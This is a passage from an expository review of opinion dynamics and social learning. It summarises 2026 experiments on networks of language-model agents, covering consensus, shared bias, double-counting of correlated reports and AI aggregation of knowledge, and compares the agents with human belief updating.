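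None of these studies measured both what people knew about the network and how they combined what they heard. Breza and colleagues asked about links but did not study how people learned through them, while Mobius and colleagues never asked students who they thought had talked to whom. A student who avoided double-counting might have remembered the source of each signal or guessed which friends had talked to each other.

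Topics that everyone discusses would be the hardest to study this way. Chandrasekhar and Jackson explain that if news reaches everybody in a single network, researchers have no differences in exposure to compare. The treasure hunt gave usable results partly because signals travelled only two steps, which left many nearly separate neighbourhoods within one university. To test the prediction that people double-count more when they talk more, researchers would need many separate communities, as in Indonesia, and would have to provide the signals themselves.

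## Networks of language-model agents

Researchers who build a network out of language models (programs that read text and write a reply) can store every message and decide who receives it. The treasure hunt's designers, by contrast, never learned what their players had said to one another. In 2026 several teams used networks of language models to test the averaging rules that theorists had proposed for people.

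### The predicted speed but not the predicted consensus

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran 764 experiments with groups of 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each group discussed one of eight topics, such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work, for 80 rounds, usually on a random network. The researchers prompted each agent with a starting position (for, neutral or against). In most runs they also told it how much weight to give its own opinion, typically 60% or 80%, and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. Each round, the agent read its own last message and its neighbours' messages and wrote a new one. A second model, GPT-5 nano, scored the messages, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

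The agents usually came close to agreeing. Across 315 runs with stated weights, the standard deviation of final opinions averaged 0.083, compared with 0.165 in 108 runs without them. But they did not settle on the consensus that the DeGroot rule predicts from their starting opinions and influences. The prediction was typically off by 0.32. When the researchers sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, it was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards approval.

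The network did predict how fast agents converged. Under the DeGroot rule, the slowest-fading disagreement shrinks each round by a factor $|\lambda_2|$, the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix in absolute size. It therefore halves in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds. On the line of A, B and C, $\lambda_2$ is one half, so the gap between the two ends halves every round. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured closely followed this formula.

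A slight pull towards one shared opinion would explain both results. Suppose that each agent averages as instructed but then moves a fraction κ of the way towards an opinion *b* that the model favours:

$$p(t+1)=(1-\kappa)\,T\,p(t)+\kappa\,b$$

The pull moves everyone in the same direction, so it has little effect on their disagreements. If $|\lambda_2|$ is 0.9 and κ is 2%, the halving time falls only from 6.6 rounds to 5.5. But the pull's effect on the consensus accumulates, and after 80 rounds the starting opinions have only a fifth of their original weight in it.

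*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found that a model of such discussions needs a pull of this kind. The researchers had 30 agents on random networks argue about climate change, vaccines or gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma3. Before each post, an agent received a reminder of its assigned position and a random sample of its neighbours' earlier posts. They scored each post by comparing a numerical representation of its text with those of a statement for and a statement against.

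They then tested which additions to the DeGroot rule improved its predictions for new runs. Adding stubbornness (a lasting attachment to one's first opinion) or homophily (here, giving more weight to neighbours with similar opinions) hardly helped. Adding a shared bias reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. It improved predictions for Gemma3 on two of the three topics. In several cases, a model in which agents ignored one another predicted best.

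The bias could reflect a belief that the language model holds, but Probine and colleagues note that it could also come from the prompts or the scoring method. If the method scores nearly all fluent text on vaccines as mildly favourable, for example, opinions will seem to drift that way whatever the agents write.

One way to limit such bias is to choose a topic on which the models have no opinion. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had groups of five agents discuss a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds. The agents started with different opinions of him and read one another's messages, and a sentiment classifier scored the messages. The DeGroot rule fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.009, but fitted Mistral Large much less well, with a total of 1.10.

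This is a weaker test than Yazici and colleagues' because He and colleagues fitted the weights to each discussion after it ended. With five agents, that means estimating 20 free weights from 95 updated opinions. A group whose opinions soon stop changing would also be easy to fit.

### Agents that report probabilities

In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues tested networks of 12 and 23 agents, all using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The agents had to combine evidence to work out which of three films the researchers had in mind. In each of 15 rounds, an agent received a new tag, such as "crime", and reported a probability for each film. It then saw its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own.

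The researchers compared these reports with the log-linear rule, which averages log odds. They gave all neighbours equal weight and asked the same language model how strongly each tag pointed to each film. The agents' beliefs stayed close to the rule's predictions, the gap did not grow over time, and both networks settled on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*.

The success partly reflects the design, because Firsova and colleagues prompted each agent twice per round, once to take in its new tag and once to combine beliefs, which are the two steps of the rule. They did not test whether another rule, such as averaging the probabilities themselves, would fit equally well. With fresh evidence in every round, many sensible rules would lead to the right film.

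Still, the contrast with Yazici and colleagues' results is informative. The film agents exchanged numbers and kept receiving evidence about a question with a right answer. The agents discussing bitcoin received no evidence, so nothing counteracted the model's own leaning.

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, compared the effects of the network and of the models in it. They placed 48 agents on each of 32 random networks and ran 2,560 simulations of ten rounds each. The agents judged medical statements, such as whether a drug treats asthma, after learning their neighbours' professional roles and how many of those neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure. The researchers measured belief by the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

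When all agents used the same Llama 3.1 model, giving them different roles had no clear effect on how much agreement grew. When some agents used versions trained on specialist material, such as clinical texts, the share holding the most common answer rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over a run. These groups started with more disagreement, so they had more room to converge. The kind of network made much less difference. Although agents saw only their neighbours' opinions, the balance of opinion in the whole population predicted the level of agreement slightly better than the neighbours' opinions did.

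### What an agent could see and what influenced it

A map of who receives whose messages shows which agents can influence one another directly, but not how much they do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish *exposure* from *realised influence*. They argue that a language model has limited attention and takes in only some of the messages it receives. In their model, the influence of agent *j* on agent *i* is

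$$C_{ij}=\frac{(W_{ij}\,\pi_j)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k (W_{ik}\,\pi_k)^{1/\beta}}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is *i*'s exposure to *j*, $\pi_j$ measures how central *j* is in the network, and β is the width of attention. Suppose an agent hears equally from three others, one of them twice as central as each of the other two. With β = 1, the most central one has 50% of the influence. In the same network, it has 99.8% with β = 0.1 and 39% with β = 3.

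Liu and colleagues prove that when attention is narrow enough and nearly all of it goes to one agent, the consensus is no more informative than eight independent signals, however large the group. When attention is very wide, agents average with equal weights, and well-connected agents still have extra influence.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. In one, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and the researchers put a confident but mistaken agent at the centre. Widening attention raised accuracy by 64 percentage points in that experiment and by 61 points in a game where 16 agents had to identify a hidden enemy.

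These experiments show the effect of a filter, not how language models distribute their own attention. The software calculated each peer's influence from the formula and showed each agent only the messages from the smallest set of peers that accounted for 90% of the total influence. In the example with β = 0.1, the agent would see only one message. To measure realised influence, researchers could show an agent all its neighbours' messages, change one, and record how much the agent's reply changes.

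Probine and colleagues' results suggest that the total weight agents give their neighbours is the hardest part of the weights to infer from a map of the network. Treating all neighbours alike predicted new runs about as well as estimating a separate weight for every link. But the map could not have shown the neighbours' combined weight in each update, which was between 0.4% and 3.6% for Llama 3.1, depending on the topic, and between 1.6% and 17% for the other two models.

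### Repeated evidence from one source

None of these experiments tested whether agents recognise redundancy. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this with a single reader instead of a network. The reader received six reports about a state that was either 0 or 1, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how closely reports from the same source depended on each other, from independent errors to exact copies. The prompt stated the degree of dependence and which reports shared a source, so there was always a correct answer.

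Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight at both intermediate levels of dependence. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them too much at every level:

| Dependence between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
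| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku thus counted three copies almost as three separate reports. A reader who did this, starting from even odds, would become 86% sure when the single source justifies only 65%. GPT-6 Luna instead gave the reports too little weight at the intermediate levels.

Telling a model to count each source only once does not reliably help. The instruction brought Haiku closer to the right answer when the reports were copies, but further from it when the reports had independent errors. With independent errors, Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and did worse because it made them discard good evidence.

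A warning about a shared source can also make a model too skeptical. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after reading one news report, 76% after three identical copies and 85% after ten. When a note said that the copies had one source, it accepted no claims, not even true ones. Discounting only the repetition would have returned acceptance to about 64%.

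The program that combines agents' reports can double-count too. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) asked a small language model to estimate a fictional company's revenue from a short memo, up to 32 times per memo. A formula that treated the estimates as independent produced ranges meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, they contained it 93% of the time.

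Averaging 32 estimates from rereadings of the same memo reduced the variance of the error by only 18%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. Two agents that have never exchanged a message can therefore share a source of error that a complete map of their conversations would not reveal.

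The wording of reports may not reveal a common source either. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by similarity to estimate how many sources they had. Rewriting the explanations in more varied styles raised the estimate by 1.4 sources, while replacing one real source with four raised it by only 0.04. However, Bara designed the rewriting to mislead and tested only one such program.

No published experiment seems to vary whether language-model agents know who heard whom, so the effect of network uncertainty on these systems appears to be untested. Shao and colleagues told every reader which reports shared a source. A small change to their task could test the effect. Experimenters could tell some readers which reports share a source, tell others only the probability that they do, and tell the rest nothing about shared sources.

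Researchers should then repeat such a test in a network, because a model that handles six labelled reports correctly may not handle reports correctly in a long discussion. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that researchers could predict how posts spread through a network from one agent's responses, but only if they measured those responses in the agent's social context.

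### An AI system that learns from the people it informs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a common source that many people might soon share. Their paper is theoretical and describes people who average opinions by the DeGroot rule while also consulting an AI system trained on those opinions. If *a* is the system's answer and $p_i$ is person *i*'s opinion, then

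$$a(t+1)=\rho\,a(t)+(1-\rho)\sum_i\alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1)=(1-c_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)+c_i\,a(t)$$

The training weight $\alpha_i$ is person *i*'s share of the training data, $c_i$ is how much she relies on the system, and ρ is how much of its previous answer the system keeps at each update. The system's first answer is the weighted average of everyone's starting opinions.

Suppose A, B and C have signals of 0, 21 and 0 and give the system half their weight. The best estimate is 7, and without the system they would settle on 9. With it, they settle on these values:

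| Training data | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| All three people equally | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Only B | 12.7 | 18.8 |

A slow system preserves the opinions people held before they influenced one another. This helps if the system drew on everyone equally, but does harm if it drew only on B. A fast system keeps learning from opinions that already reflect its own earlier answers and give B too much weight.

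The main theorem concerns a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group. If updating is slower than a certain threshold, a range of training weights would improve on having no AI system, whatever the degree of segregation within given limits and however much each group relies on the system. If updating is faster, practically no choice of weights would do so in all these cases.

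When both groups rely on the system equally, too much weight on the majority always makes learning worse. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, this happens once the majority's share of the training weight exceeds 80%. Favouring the minority can help learning at moderate levels of segregation but harms it when segregation is very low or very high.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that separate systems for separate topics, each trained on the group that knows the topic, always improve learning. Replacing them with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the model favours the specialised systems by assuming that their designers know which group is informed. People without information also start with an estimate of zero instead of no opinion, so a system that includes them in its training data learns from numbers that reflect no information.

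These people never consider how much of the system's answer came from their own circle. A Bayesian would try to subtract the overlap, as agent 0 did with the crowd's common source, but would need to know the training weights as well as the network.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments on language models would be a cheap way to study human learning if models responded to others as people do. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by repeating an experiment in which 341 people rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then change their own. The researchers gave 12 language models each participant's demographic details and personality scores, and showed them the same ratings from others.

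The models were a poor substitute for human participants. Their first ratings differed clearly from people's in 10 of the 12 cases, and they generally changed their ratings more than people did. The correlation between a participant's change of opinion and the gap between her first rating and the average rating she saw was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the models, and around 0.5 for many of them.

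The finding that models conform more than people may not hold in other settings. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was one of the models that followed others more closely than people did, but Llama 3.1 agents almost ignored their neighbours in the discussions that Probine and colleagues studied. The two studies used different model versions, prompts and measures, so how strongly a language model responds to others has to be measured separately for each task.
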